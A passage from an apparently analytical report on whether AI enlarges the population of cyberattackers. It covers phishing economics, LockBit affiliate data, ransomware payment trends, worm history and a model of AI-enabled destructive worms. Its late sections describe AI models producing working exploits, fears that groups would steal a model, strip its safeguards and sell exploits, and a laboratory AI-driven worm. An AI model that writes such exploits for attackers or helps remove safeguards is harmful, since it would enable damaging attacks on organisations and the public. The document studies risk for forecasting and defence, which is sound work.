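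A forecast that raises theft in proportion to effort is too high on either side of the peak. In the first step of the example, it would predict $4.2 million instead of $2.4 million. This is a problem for Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the harm AI adds through the least skilled attackers, partly by phishing, because their method does not account for attackers competing for the same victims.

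Low earnings don't necessarily keep newcomers away. Schneier (2012), in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, quotes a later essay by the same researchers, in which they call cybercrime "a relentless, low-profit struggle for the majority". They suggest that stories of easy money keep attracting beginners to replace those who give up, and that experienced phishers may earn more by selling tools to beginners than by phishing. The hidden recipients in free kits fit this account. So does LabHost's average of two months' fees per paying customer, although many customers may have joined shortly before the police closed the service.

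### New victims and other harms

The argument depends on the pool of victims staying much the same, but a new tool can enlarge it. One-time codes had protected many people whose passwords phishers could steal. LabHost and Tycoon 2FA let customers capture or bypass those codes, which made the accounts worth attacking again. In the invented example, this would raise hourly earnings, so effort and theft could both grow.

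It also applies only to stolen money, which Herley and Florêncio consider less important than the loss of trust in email and online commerce. If stolen money were all that mattered, they point out, the authorities could reduce it by encouraging as many people as possible to phish. Florêncio and Herley (2012) write that cleaning up after an attack costs victims far more than the attacker gains, and that new entrants "generate more harm for users than profit for themselves". An extra million phishing emails takes up people's time even if no money is stolen.

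Phishing can also lead to more serious attacks. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) describes break-ins that locked entire networks and interrupted patient care. A phisher who disrupts one hospital doesn't leave fewer hospitals for others to disrupt, unless the remaining hospitals improve their defences in response. The number of attackers therefore matters much more for harms like these than for theft from a limited pool.

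### Have losses fallen?

Herley and Florêncio thought phishing losses were probably declining. For 2008, they estimated that phishers stole $61 million a year in the United States. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of those users had an account compromised, and that each user with a compromised account lost $200. They warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

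The $200 figure was the median loss in a survey whose mean was $886. A total should normally be calculated from the mean, which would give about $270 million, but the estimate used the median because a few exaggerated claims can distort a survey's mean. In one US government survey of identity theft, including one person's doubtful claim of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

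Recent figures don't support a decline. Victims reported losing $215.8 million to phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI's figures were about $19 million for 2023 and $70 million for 2024. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, according to SOCRadar. Losses rose elevenfold while complaints fell by a third, which may partly reflect changes in what victims report or how the FBI classifies those reports.

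The FBI's phishing category also leaves out much of what phishing leads to. Business email fraud, which often begins with a stolen password, has its own category and cost victims $3.05 billion in 2025. Google alleges in a lawsuit that one service, Outsider Enterprise, has stolen $1.9 billion from victims in 95 countries since July 2023, according to BroBible's *FBI, Google Take Down AI-Powered Cybercrime Ring*. If that is accurate, the service took roughly $650 million a year, far more than the 2008 estimate for the whole United States.

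These numbers are evidence against the prediction that easier phishing reduces the total amount stolen. They don't refute the weaker claim that theft grows more slowly than the number of phishers, because nobody has a yearly count of phishers to compare with the losses.

### AI and phishing

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, but they cover every type of crime, from investment scams to extortion. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, so the true share is probably higher. Estimating uplift also requires knowing how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI, which these figures can't show.

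Experts consulted for SaferAI's risk models expected AI to help low-level phishing most, but phishing has declined among the accounts that AI companies ban for misuse. Criminal services have nevertheless adopted AI. Outsider Enterprise used it to create fake websites, but kits had already made that easy, so beginners may have gained little.

EvilTokens, which Microsoft took offline in September 2026, used AI for a harder part of the work. It helped customers search the inboxes they had broken into and find the best way to make money from them, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). This help could bring a newcomer's harm per success closer to that of an experienced fraudster. But EvilTokens cost $7,500 for the first year ($1,500 to join and $500 a month), compared with about $3,000 for a year of LabHost at its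 average fee, so it probably appealed more to criminals who already made money from stolen accounts than to curious beginners.

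## Ransomware-as-a-service

A phisher who steals an employee's password may get into the employer's network, where a ransomware attack can earn far more than emptying one person's bank account. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to restore them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak site". In ransomware-as-a-service, the developers leave most attacks to affiliates, who use the developers' software and give them a share of each ransom.

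### How affiliates work

LockBit, which appeared in 2019, became one of the largest of these services. In May 2025 someone broke into its affiliate website and leaked the database. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, uses that database to reconstruct an attack step by step. The affiliate logged in, chose the type of computer system to attack, entered some details about the victim and received a finished program, known as a build. Half of those who made a build did so within about seven hours of opening an account.

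The affiliate then had to get the program onto the victim's network. Once the program had encrypted the files, it left a note linking to a chat page on LockBit's site, where the affiliate negotiated the ransom. In most services, the victim pays the developers, who typically keep 20% and pass on the rest. LockBit instead let affiliates collect the ransom and send back 20%. Affiliates had good reason to pay, because only LockBit's administrator could provide the tool that decrypted the files.

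Affiliates who can't break into a network can buy access from an access broker, a criminal who specialises in break-ins. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware attackers received. But much of the cheap access is of limited use, and full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium.

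The affiliate model removed the need for attackers to write reliable encryption software, run a payment site or manage decryption keys, and brokers removed part of the work of breaking in. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) warned that toolkits and affiliate programmes enabled "even a novice user" to create and launch ransomware. An affiliate still has to turn one stolen login into control of many machines, negotiate with the victim and launder the money.

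### LockBit's affiliates

In February 2024 an international police operation took control of LockBit's systems. The UK's National Crime Agency later published a breakdown of 194 affiliates in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024). The table compares these affiliates with the users in the 2025 leak, which covers LockBit's attempt to rebuild. The agency doesn't say how many affiliates received a ransom, so the figure of 80 is the 119 who negotiated minus the 39 of them who apparently were never paid.

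| | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

Up to 114 of the original 194 affiliates earned nothing, even though they had paid thousands to join, according to the agency. Some of them may still have done a lot of damage, since victims can lose files even if they never negotiate. The 194 affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, an average of 36 each. At least 2,110 victims negotiated, or about 18 for each affiliate who negotiated. LockBit claimed to have expelled an affiliate who attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, but that affiliate went on to build 127 attacks and negotiate with victims 50 times.

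An assessor who multiplied what a paid affiliate earned by LockBit's total of 194 affiliates would overestimate the group's total income by a factor of about 2.4. The same method could produce a much larger error for booters, where most people who register never attack anyone. Joining LockBit took more money and effort than opening a booter account, which probably discouraged people who were only curious.

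After the police operation, LockBit made joining easier by no longer vetting affiliates and by charging an entry fee of only $777, which Gray and colleagues think may have been meant to attract less experienced people. The site created 3,693 payment addresses for visitors who followed an invitation link, but only 72 led to a registration. Some of the addresses were probably created for researchers or for people who clicked more than once.

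The easier terms brought in 75 users, few of whom earned anything. A single payment of around $2.1 million made up 86% of the roughly $2.46 million in ransom, and the other 17 averaged about $20,000. Inexperience does not fully explain these low earnings. The leak covers little more than four months, so some negotiations may have been unfinished, and the police had damaged LockBit's reputation and driven away well-known affiliates.

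Gray and colleagues report an even steeper decline in the share of successful attacks ending in payment, from 54% to 11.5%. The 54% is misleading because it comes from dividing the 80 paid affiliates by the 148 affiliates who built attacks, so it doesn't show what share of victims paid.

They conclude that breaking in was the main technical obstacle, because making a build takes little skill but only 156 of 1,183 builds (13%) infected a victim. The 13% figure probably exaggerates the difficulty, since affiliates often made several builds for one target. Of the 54 affiliates who made a build, 35 got as far as negotiating, so breaking in seems to have stopped about a third of them. Of those who negotiated, 25 failed because nobody paid.

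AI that writes ransomware gives unskilled people something they could already rent. AI that breaks into networks would help more affiliates get as far as negotiating with victims, but it wouldn't make victims more willing to pay.

### New groups or new names?

Since 2021, leaks have made several large gangs' ransomware available for free, including Babuk, Conti and LockBit 3.0. Anyone with a copy can attack without joining a service or sharing the ransom. If a lack of software had been holding many people back, the leaks should have produced a wave of new attackers.

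Cisco Talos reports that leaks of ransomware code let unsophisticated criminals make their own ransomware with little effort or knowledge, and that more variants appeared as a result. The security firm Kaspersky says in a press release published by Zawya that organised gangs often have their own software, while criminals working alone frequently rely on leaked versions. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told the news site The Record that his company had identified 88 "new" variants in the first four months of 2023, most made from recycled code.

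A new variant doesn't have to come from a new criminal. Allender and Sirokova (2025), of the security firm Rapid7, examined a program that its distributors called Babuk 2.0 and found that it was LockBit 3.0 under another name. Established gangs also use leaked software, as LockBit did in 2023 when it built a version with leaked Conti code.

Ransom payments give a better idea than family names of who is behind the attacks. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) traced payments on the Bitcoin network and found that most ransomware families overlapped heavily. The overlap could mean that one gang had changed its name or that affiliates worked for several gangs. Either way, a count of families would exceed the number of separate groups. *Unveiling Dynamics and Patterns* (2024) cites industry research that counted more than 10,000 variants in the first half of 2022. The average variant lasted only 70 days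 that year, and a small group of people dominated the trade.

Reports from banks and other financial firms to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, show a similar concentration. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) lists 267 ransomware variants, but the ten most lucrative accounted for about $1.5 billion of the more than $2.1 billion in reported payments. Even a frequently used variant may earn little. Phobos had the fourth-highest number of reported incidents, at 202, but accounted for less than 1% of the money. The median Phobos ransom was $32,500, compared with about $259,000 for the gang ALPHV.

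The leaks probably enabled some new attackers, especially people working alone. But a forecaster who treated 88 new variants as 88 new gangs would overestimate the number of new attackers, and would overestimate the added ransom even more.

### More attacks, but no more ransom

The table combines several sources because none covers everything. FinCEN counted the incidents from 2021 to 2024. The ransom totals come from Chainalysis. Its early estimates for 2021 to 2023 are taken from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share of victims who paid from 2022 to 2024. The 2026 figures for groups and victims come from the security firm Check Point, as reported in Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

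| Period | Active groups | Victims | Ransom paid | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 1,403 reported incidents | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | – | 1,206 reported incidents | $567 million | 79% |
| 2023 | – | 1,512 reported incidents | $1.1 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | – | 1,476 reported incidents | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | Up to 85 | 50% more on leak sites than in 2024 | $820 million | 28% |
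| July to September 2026 | 117 | 2,830 on leak sites | No total yet | About 20% |

The last payment share comes from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Coveware helps companies respond to ransomware, so its figure covers only cases it worked on and may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Chainalysis expects to raise its 2025 total to $900 million or more as it identifies further payments. It is therefore safer to say that payments have stalled than that they have fallen.

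FinCEN's incident counts may miss much of the growth in attacks. They come from financial firms, which mostly learn of an attack when money is transferred, and only 176 of the 7,395 reports it received for 2022 to 2024 concerned victims who didn't pay. If attacks doubled but the number of paying victims stayed the same, FinCEN's counts would barely change.

Leak sites can overstate the number of victims, because gangs want to look busy. Chainalysis quotes the incident response firm Arete, which saw several groups repost old victims or copy them from rivals in 2025. In July 2026 a group called DeadLock posted a batch of victims that apparently came from older attacks. Independent trackers roughly agree on how many names appear, but they are counting the gangs' own claims, so their agreement doesn't rule out exaggeration. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports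 that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 victims. Check Point counted 2,830 for the same quarter.

The difference between attacks and payments is easier to explain when the total is split into three parts:

*total ransom = number of victims × share who pay × average payment*

If Chainalysis's payment rates apply to the victims listed on leak sites, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, because the number of victims rose 50% while the share who paid fell from 64% to 28%. Total payments fell by only 8%, so the average payment must then have risen by about 40%.

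On these figures, refusal to pay is the main reason that ransom payments didn't grow with the number of attacks. Coveware thinks more victims refuse because nobody can verify a promise to delete stolen data. The police found that LockBit did not routinely delete data after payment, and that its decryption tools sometimes failed. The effect of better backups is hard to separate from the effect of refusal, because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. Coveware also describes a shift towards stealing data without encrypting anything, which is easier for attackers but gives them less to bargain with.

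The median ransomware payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556 in 2025, so smaller targets don't explain that year's figures well. The founder of eCrime.ch, which tracks leak sites, told Chainalysis that gangs were concentrating on small and medium-sized companies, but that should have reduced the typical payment. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the rise to gangs focusing on larger victims. Both accounts could be right if gangs attacked more small companies but fewer of those companies paid.

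Police action explains more of the drop in 2024. The FBI disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, two months before the operation against LockBit. According to FinCEN, reported payments then fell by about a third, from $1.1 billion to $734 million, while reported incidents fell by only 2%. The National Crime Agency says monthly LockBit attacks in the UK fell by 73%, and that less sophisticated affiliates seemed to be behind the remaining attacks. Disrupting two gangs that collected unusually large ransoms could easily reduce payments much more than incidents. It would explain a continued stall in payments in 2025 less well, since claimed attacks rose by half that year.

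There is only indirect evidence that new attackers are weaker. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups accounted for 71% of claimed victims in the first quarter of 2026, 58% in the second and 49% in the third. Some new ransomware was also badly made, such as VolkLocker, whose flawed encryption let some victims recover their files without paying. Both facts are consistent with a growing number of less capable attackers. However, nobody has published payment rates by attackers' experience, so we can't tell how much of the stall is due to newcomers and how much is due to victims who would have refused to pay any attacker.

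As with phishing, attackers' income is a poor measure of harm. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year. A company that refuses to pay may still have to stop work and rebuild its systems. If newcomers attack many companies but collect little, a forecast of disruption needs to include them even though they add little to total ransom payments.

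### What an early estimate would have missed

An assessor in the mid-2010s, before affiliate programmes dominated ransomware, might have counted the people who could write ransomware and run a campaign with it. The business was then small. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) traced at least $12.8 million in ransom to 35 families between 2013 and mid-2017, an average of less than $3 million a year. The total for 2023 was nearly 400 times that annual average. But the early figure is a minimum, and attackers later learned to demand millions from companies instead of hundreds of dollars from individuals, so most of the growth could have happened with far fewer than 400 times as many attackers.

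LockBit's records allow a rough estimate of how many attackers the assessor would have missed. Officials believed that LockBit accounted for 25% of all ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence*. If its 194 affiliates were about as active as those of other groups, there were about 780 affiliates worldwide. Chainalysis mentions up to 85 active groups in 2025, which would mean about nine affiliates per group. An assessor who counted one attacker per group would miss roughly 90% of them. If the assessor instead counted one attacker for each of FinCEN's 267 variants, the share missed would be about two-thirds, though many of those variants were probably old ones under new names.

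An estimate based on people who ran their own ransomware would therefore have been too low by a factor of between three and nine. Even this wide range depends on shaky assumptions. Affiliates who worked for several gangs are counted more than once, so 780 is too high. But TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* describes the accounts as belonging to "groups and individuals", so one account could represent several people. A gang may also have more than one developer.

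The calculation also assumes that affiliates couldn't have run their own ransomware, but some surely could have. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) found that ransomware-as-a-service existed alongside an older "commodity" trade in simpler ransomware. A few skilled affiliates may have preferred to rent better software, and the assessor would have counted them from the start.

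Other affiliates were experienced criminals who had never used ransomware. *Money Over Morals* (2023) describes how members of the group behind Dyre, malware for robbing bank accounts, moved to a similar program called TrickBot after Dyre's takedown in 2015. The Ryuk and Conti ransomware gangs later got access to victims' computers through TrickBot and shared members with the group behind it. A count of ransomware attackers in 2015 would have left these people out, even though they were already committing serious crimes.

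Someone who could use ransomware only because of the affiliate model is a newly enabled ransomware attacker, even if they committed other crimes before. A forecast of harm from ransomware should include all the harm they do with it, but a forecast of harm from all cybercrime should subtract the harm they would otherwise have done. For example, if a thief who did $100,000 of harm a year with banking malware switches to ransomware and does $300,000, total harm from cybercrime rises by only $200,000 a year.

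The published figures don't show how many affiliates switched in this way, because neither the National Crime Agency's breakdown nor the 2025 leak includes their earlier crimes. The 42 groups that Check Point first saw in the third quarter of 2026 could likewise be beginners, old gangs under new names or former affiliates of larger gangs. Pogorelec reports that affiliates who left LockBit after the police operation may have settled with rivals and declined to return.

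Some participants must be new to crime. Police who broke up the KillSec gang in 2026 arrested a suspected operator aged 16, who would have been a small child when the first affiliate programmes appeared. But every criminal trade recruits young people to replace those who retire or go to prison. To show that the affiliate model enlarged the attacker population, researchers would need to know how many ransomware recruits would have managed an attack without it.

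## Computer worms, the 2017 leak of NSA tools, and a model of AI-built worms

A computer worm copies itself from each infected machine to others, so a single release can reach millions of computers, whereas ransomware affiliates have to break into one network after another. From 1999 to 2004, hackers working alone released major worms nearly every year. Then they almost completely stopped, which makes worms a rare case of an attacker population that shrank.

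### The lone worm authors

Halstead and Righetti take their history from a list of costly cyberattacks between 1998 and 2023, which includes 17 worms. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the losses from such attacks, compiled the list from public sources.

| Who released the worm | 1998–2004 | 2005–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hackers | 8 | 0 |
| Organised groups | 1 | 2 |
| States | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 4 | 0 |

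Five of the eight attributions to lone hackers are uncertain, but the three firm ones show what one person could do. ILOVEYOU spread by email in 2000 and corrupted people's documents. Its author apparently wanted to prove his skill, and by one estimate he wrote it in two weeks. It infected about 50 million computers, some 200 times as many as the North Korean worm WannaCry did in 2017. The author of Sasser, a 2004 worm, probably had a similar motive and took about two months to write it.

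The list is much less reliable about how much damage worms did than about who released them and when. It puts the cost of two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at more than $60 billion each, but Halstead and Righetti think both figures are far too high. Many of the early estimates came from a consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating to attract customers.

### How the population shrank

Worms became harder to write because software companies responded to them. Most early worms arrived as email attachments, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that soon stopped more than 90% of spam. That year it also began releasing security patches on a regular schedule. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Malware also took more labour to write. In a sample that Halstead and Righetti cite, the average program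 took about one person-month in 2000 and ten in 2018.

Very few people now seem able to write the kind of exploit a major worm needs, judging by the price. Brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. If even a small share of the world's hobbyist hackers could produce such exploits, many would presumably sell them, and the price would fall sharply.

Willingness may have fallen as well. Worm authors often faced prosecution, and criminals who wanted money found that a worm could attract too much attention. Conficker infected about 10 million computers starting in 2008, but the Ukrainian gang behind it never used them for a major attack because it feared the consequences. The list of attacks can't show how much of the decline came from lost ability and how much from lost willingness. Halstead and Righetti put most weight on ability, at least for hobbyists, who had often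 released worms for reasons other than money.

A forecast that held the number of attackers fixed would have been much too high. An assessor in 2004 who expected the recent rate of about two major worms a year to continue would have predicted nearly 40 by 2023, but the list has four. An assessor who uses today's low rate as a baseline could make a forecast that is too low.

### The hardest part becomes free

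In 2016 a hacking group called the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It wanted $560 million for them and received bids of about $1,000. On 14 April 2017 the group published some of the most powerful tools for free. They included EternalBlue, an exploit that NSA analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year developing.

Halstead and Righetti call exploits of this kind "elite exploits", meaning that they work without any action by the victim, give the attacker extensive control and affect software on more than 10 million computers. The researchers estimate that developing one costs between $100,000 and $1 million, mostly for skilled labour, but after the leak anyone could download one.

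North Korea released WannaCry four weeks later. The worm encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom, until a security researcher found a way to switch it off after seven hours. Russia released NotPetya at the end of June. It targeted Ukraine but also hit foreign companies with offices there, and reached about 670,000 computers. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $1–4 billion for WannaCry and around $10 billion for NotPetya.

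The leak was a natural experiment because it changed one condition and left most others the same. It made the hardest part of building a worm available to about a million hobbyist hackers and tens of thousands of professionals. If that part had been the only thing stopping them, some of them should have released worms, but the only major worms came from two states.

The comparison between states and hobbyists isn't entirely fair, because both states had a head start. Russian hackers began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's exploits by February. An early version of WannaCry also existed by February, though it could not yet spread. A hobbyist who first saw the tools in April had to write everything else from scratch.

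The leak may not have made Russia more capable either. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably write elite exploits already but preferred to save them for spying, since an exploit loses most of its value once victims discover it. Russia didn't have to develop the leaked exploits, and they were about to become useless anyway. If they are right, the leak made Russia more willing to use an exploit in a worm, but it may have given North Korea a new ability.

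### Too little skill or too little time?

Hobbyists may have been absent because the rest of the work was still too hard for them. Even North Korea's state hackers made many errors in WannaCry, including mistakes in the payment system that left them with little money. Halstead and Righetti's guesses for the labour behind WannaCry, apart from the exploit, range from 3 to 25 person-months.

The other explanation is that hobbyists ran out of time. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, and Halstead and Righetti think a worm based on the leaked tools would have been effective for only about three months. Their lowest guess is that a single hacker as skilled as the North Koreans would have needed all three months to build one, and their middle guess is a year. A capable individual would have been too slow to finish before the patch spread, unlike a team of state employees.

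A third worm, EternalRocks, complicates both accounts. It appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, while WannaCry used two. Some observers considered it more complex than WannaCry, but it did no deliberate damage, and its author shut it down within weeks, after press coverage. Nobody has established who made it or how skilled they were. If the author was a lone hacker, at least one person outside a government had the skill and time to build such a worm but chose not to destroy anything with it.

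The leak is therefore good evidence that hobbyists couldn't easily build a destructive worm in three months, but weak evidence about what they could do in a year. If they lacked skills other than writing exploits, an AI system that only wrote exploits would enable few of them to build a worm, although a system good at that would probably be good at the rest of the programming too. If they lacked time, AI could help by finding flaws that nobody has patched, since the time limit would not start until someone noticed the attack.

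### Five classes of attacker

Halstead and Righetti used this history to build a model of destructive worms, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They divide attackers into five classes. For each class, they estimate the chance that at least one member would be willing to release such a worm in a given year, if able. They also estimate the chances that a member could write an elite exploit with a year's work and that a member who already had one could do the rest.

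The table gives their own median estimate, followed by the medians for four cybersecurity experts and for 13 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. None of these figures assumes better AI.

| Class | Number | At least one willing | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
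| Individual professional | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| Team of 100 state hackers | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Team of 1,000 state hackers | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

The attacker population could grow so much if AI removed the main obstacle because the largest classes are the most likely to contain someone willing but the least likely to be able. Respondents disagreed most about teams of ten, a class that includes criminal gangs and well-funded terrorist groups. Halstead and Righetti expect gangs to avoid destructive worms for the same reason Conficker's owners did, and no terrorist group is known to have released a major one. The superforecasters still thought at least one such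 team would very probably be willing.

For each class, the model multiplies the chance of being capable by the chance that someone is willing. If the results for the five classes are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>5</sub>, then

*chance of a major worm in a year = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)(1 − p<sub>4</sub>)(1 − p<sub>5</sub>)*

The expected yearly damage from the first attack is this chance multiplied by the damage from one worm, which the researchers estimate at $1 billion to $150 billion.

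Using only the medians from the table gives a yearly chance of about 4% on the researchers' own figures, 38% on the experts' and 26% on the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti's published results differ because they ran simulations over the full range of estimates. Two major destructive worms since 2009 imply about 13% a year. On all three sets of figures, almost all the risk without better AI comes from states and organised teams, while hobbyists and individual professionals together add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

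The researchers then suppose that AI enables a quarter of individual professionals to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. The formula keeps willingness the same with and without AI, unlike Righetti's bioterrorism model. This makes little difference for hobbyists and professionals, because the estimates already make it likely that each class has a willing member.

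### How the size of a class enters

The model has no separate term for the number of people in a class. A class's size affects only willingness, since a class of a million is more likely than a class of five to contain somebody willing. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

The missing term matters because the model assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable. Suppose a quarter of professionals can write the exploit and 8% of those can do the rest. Then 2% can build a worm, which is 2,000 people out of 100,000. But the model's formula uses 2% as the chance that all 100,000 are capable and 98% as the chance that none are. It multiplies the 2% by the chance that at least one is willing, so the result can never exceed 2%, however many people are willing.

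Counting individuals gives a different answer. The table assumes that 2% of 100,000 professionals are capable and that ability and willingness are unrelated.

| Average number willing in a year | Chance of an attack, model's formula | Chance of an attack, counting individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 86% |

The two methods nearly agree when about one person a year is willing, but they differ greatly when a hundred are. The estimated probability that at least one person is willing can't be used to tell ten willing people from a hundred, because it is close to 100% in both cases.

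The early worms give some idea of which row of the table is realistic. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine worms that lone hackers released for destructive reasons from 1998 to 2005, or roughly one a year at most, when the work was much easier. This suggests that the top rows are more realistic. But the count includes only famous worms, so more people were probably willing to try. If there were ten a year, the formula would give about a ninth of the chance obtained by counting individuals.

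The equal-capability assumption makes sense for some kinds of uncertainty. Individuals at this level may nearly all be able, or nearly all unable, to get a worm past modern defences, and counting them separately would then exaggerate the risk. But the assumption fits the AI scenario badly, because in that scenario a quarter of professionals can write the exploit and the rest can't.

### What the estimates show

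Halstead and Righetti find that the AI scenario would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The scenario's newly capable professionals alone can't account for much of this increase. Under any of the three sets of figures, raising only their chance of writing the exploit to 25% adds less than two percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. Respondents expected that AI able to help lone professionals this much would help stronger groups too.

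The researchers also asked people to estimate the risk directly, without the formula. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% in the AI scenario, about 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, a threefold increase. Respondents said the risk rose because lone professionals are numerous and less restrained than major states. Their direct estimates could account for the number of attackers, which the formula mostly could not.

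The median expert's expected damage from all destructive worms in 2026, including any after the first, rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. The three- to fivefold increases may still be informative, but the dollar totals deserve little weight.

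The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second. The capability and willingness figures come from the second round, which had only four experts, so one expert changing an answer could move the median a long way. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report.

The researchers' figures aren't an independent check on the survey either, because the researchers adjusted several of their capability estimates to fit the respondents' views. These included estimates of how well hobbyists and professionals could do the work that remains after the exploit. The broad agreement among the three groups therefore comes partly from the method.

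Counting only the first attack also limits how much extra attackers can add to the estimate, because further attacks make no difference once one is certain. Halstead and Righetti chose this limit because a major worm could either prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and they had no good way to model which effect would be larger. In the early 2000s, better defences took years to arrive. The list has six major worms before 2003, when Microsoft began releasing patches regularly, and seven more in 2003 and 2004.

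The model also uses the same range of damage for every class, although newcomers might do more harm per attack than states. North Korea's worm had an off switch, and Russia limited how NotPetya spread. Halstead and Righetti estimate that versions without such limits could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. A lone hacker who wants to cause chaos has less reason to build in limits, and an incompetent one may fail to make them work. The programmer who wrote Melissa, a 1999 worm, claimed its damage was accidental. In the invented example, each newcomer did far less harm than an existing attacker, but this may not be true for attacks that spread by themselves.

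### When AI could reach this level

Respondents also predicted when AI would reach the ability in the scenario. The median was 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters according to the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 according to a later chapter. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts now appear conservative, because AI models became much better at writing exploits in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, did so 181 times. By September, OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

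When they finished the report, Halstead and Righetti didn't think AI had met the scenario's conditions, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they found it difficult to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet them. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. The number of people who could build a worm therefore depends heavily on who can get past such restrictions. Survey respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and individual professionals, the two classes that AI would otherwise enlarge most. Many worried that a more sophisticated group would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Customers who could never have stolen the model themselves would then have the exploits, much as Blackhole's customers did.

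Some worms may not need an elite exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory worm that uses AI to attack different flaws as it spreads. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) reports that it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week. In October, Anthropic warned that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart gadgets, according to eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). Halstead and Righetti left out worms that adapt after release, but acknowledge that such worms might become feasible sooner than the kind they modelled. If so, their estimate could miss newly enabled attackers who never write an elite exploit.

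Defenders could also shrink the population of capable attackers again. Software companies can use the same AI to find flaws before they release a product, and Halstead and Righetti think this could start to help 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool appears, as newer software replaces old. They expect the risk to rise in the first weeks and months, while users are still installing patches, and are unsure about the longer term. An estimate for the year after a model's release may therefore need to count many people who are newly capable of attacks but would not be a few years later.

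## A model of lone-attacker bioterrorism

One person could in principle cause a disaster with a contagious virus, just as one could with a computer worm. Righetti's 2025 model estimates how much AI could raise the risk of such a biological attack. Unlike the later worm model, it has separate terms for the number of people in each group and the share of them who are capable of an attack, so readers can see how much of the estimated risk comes from newly enabled attackers.

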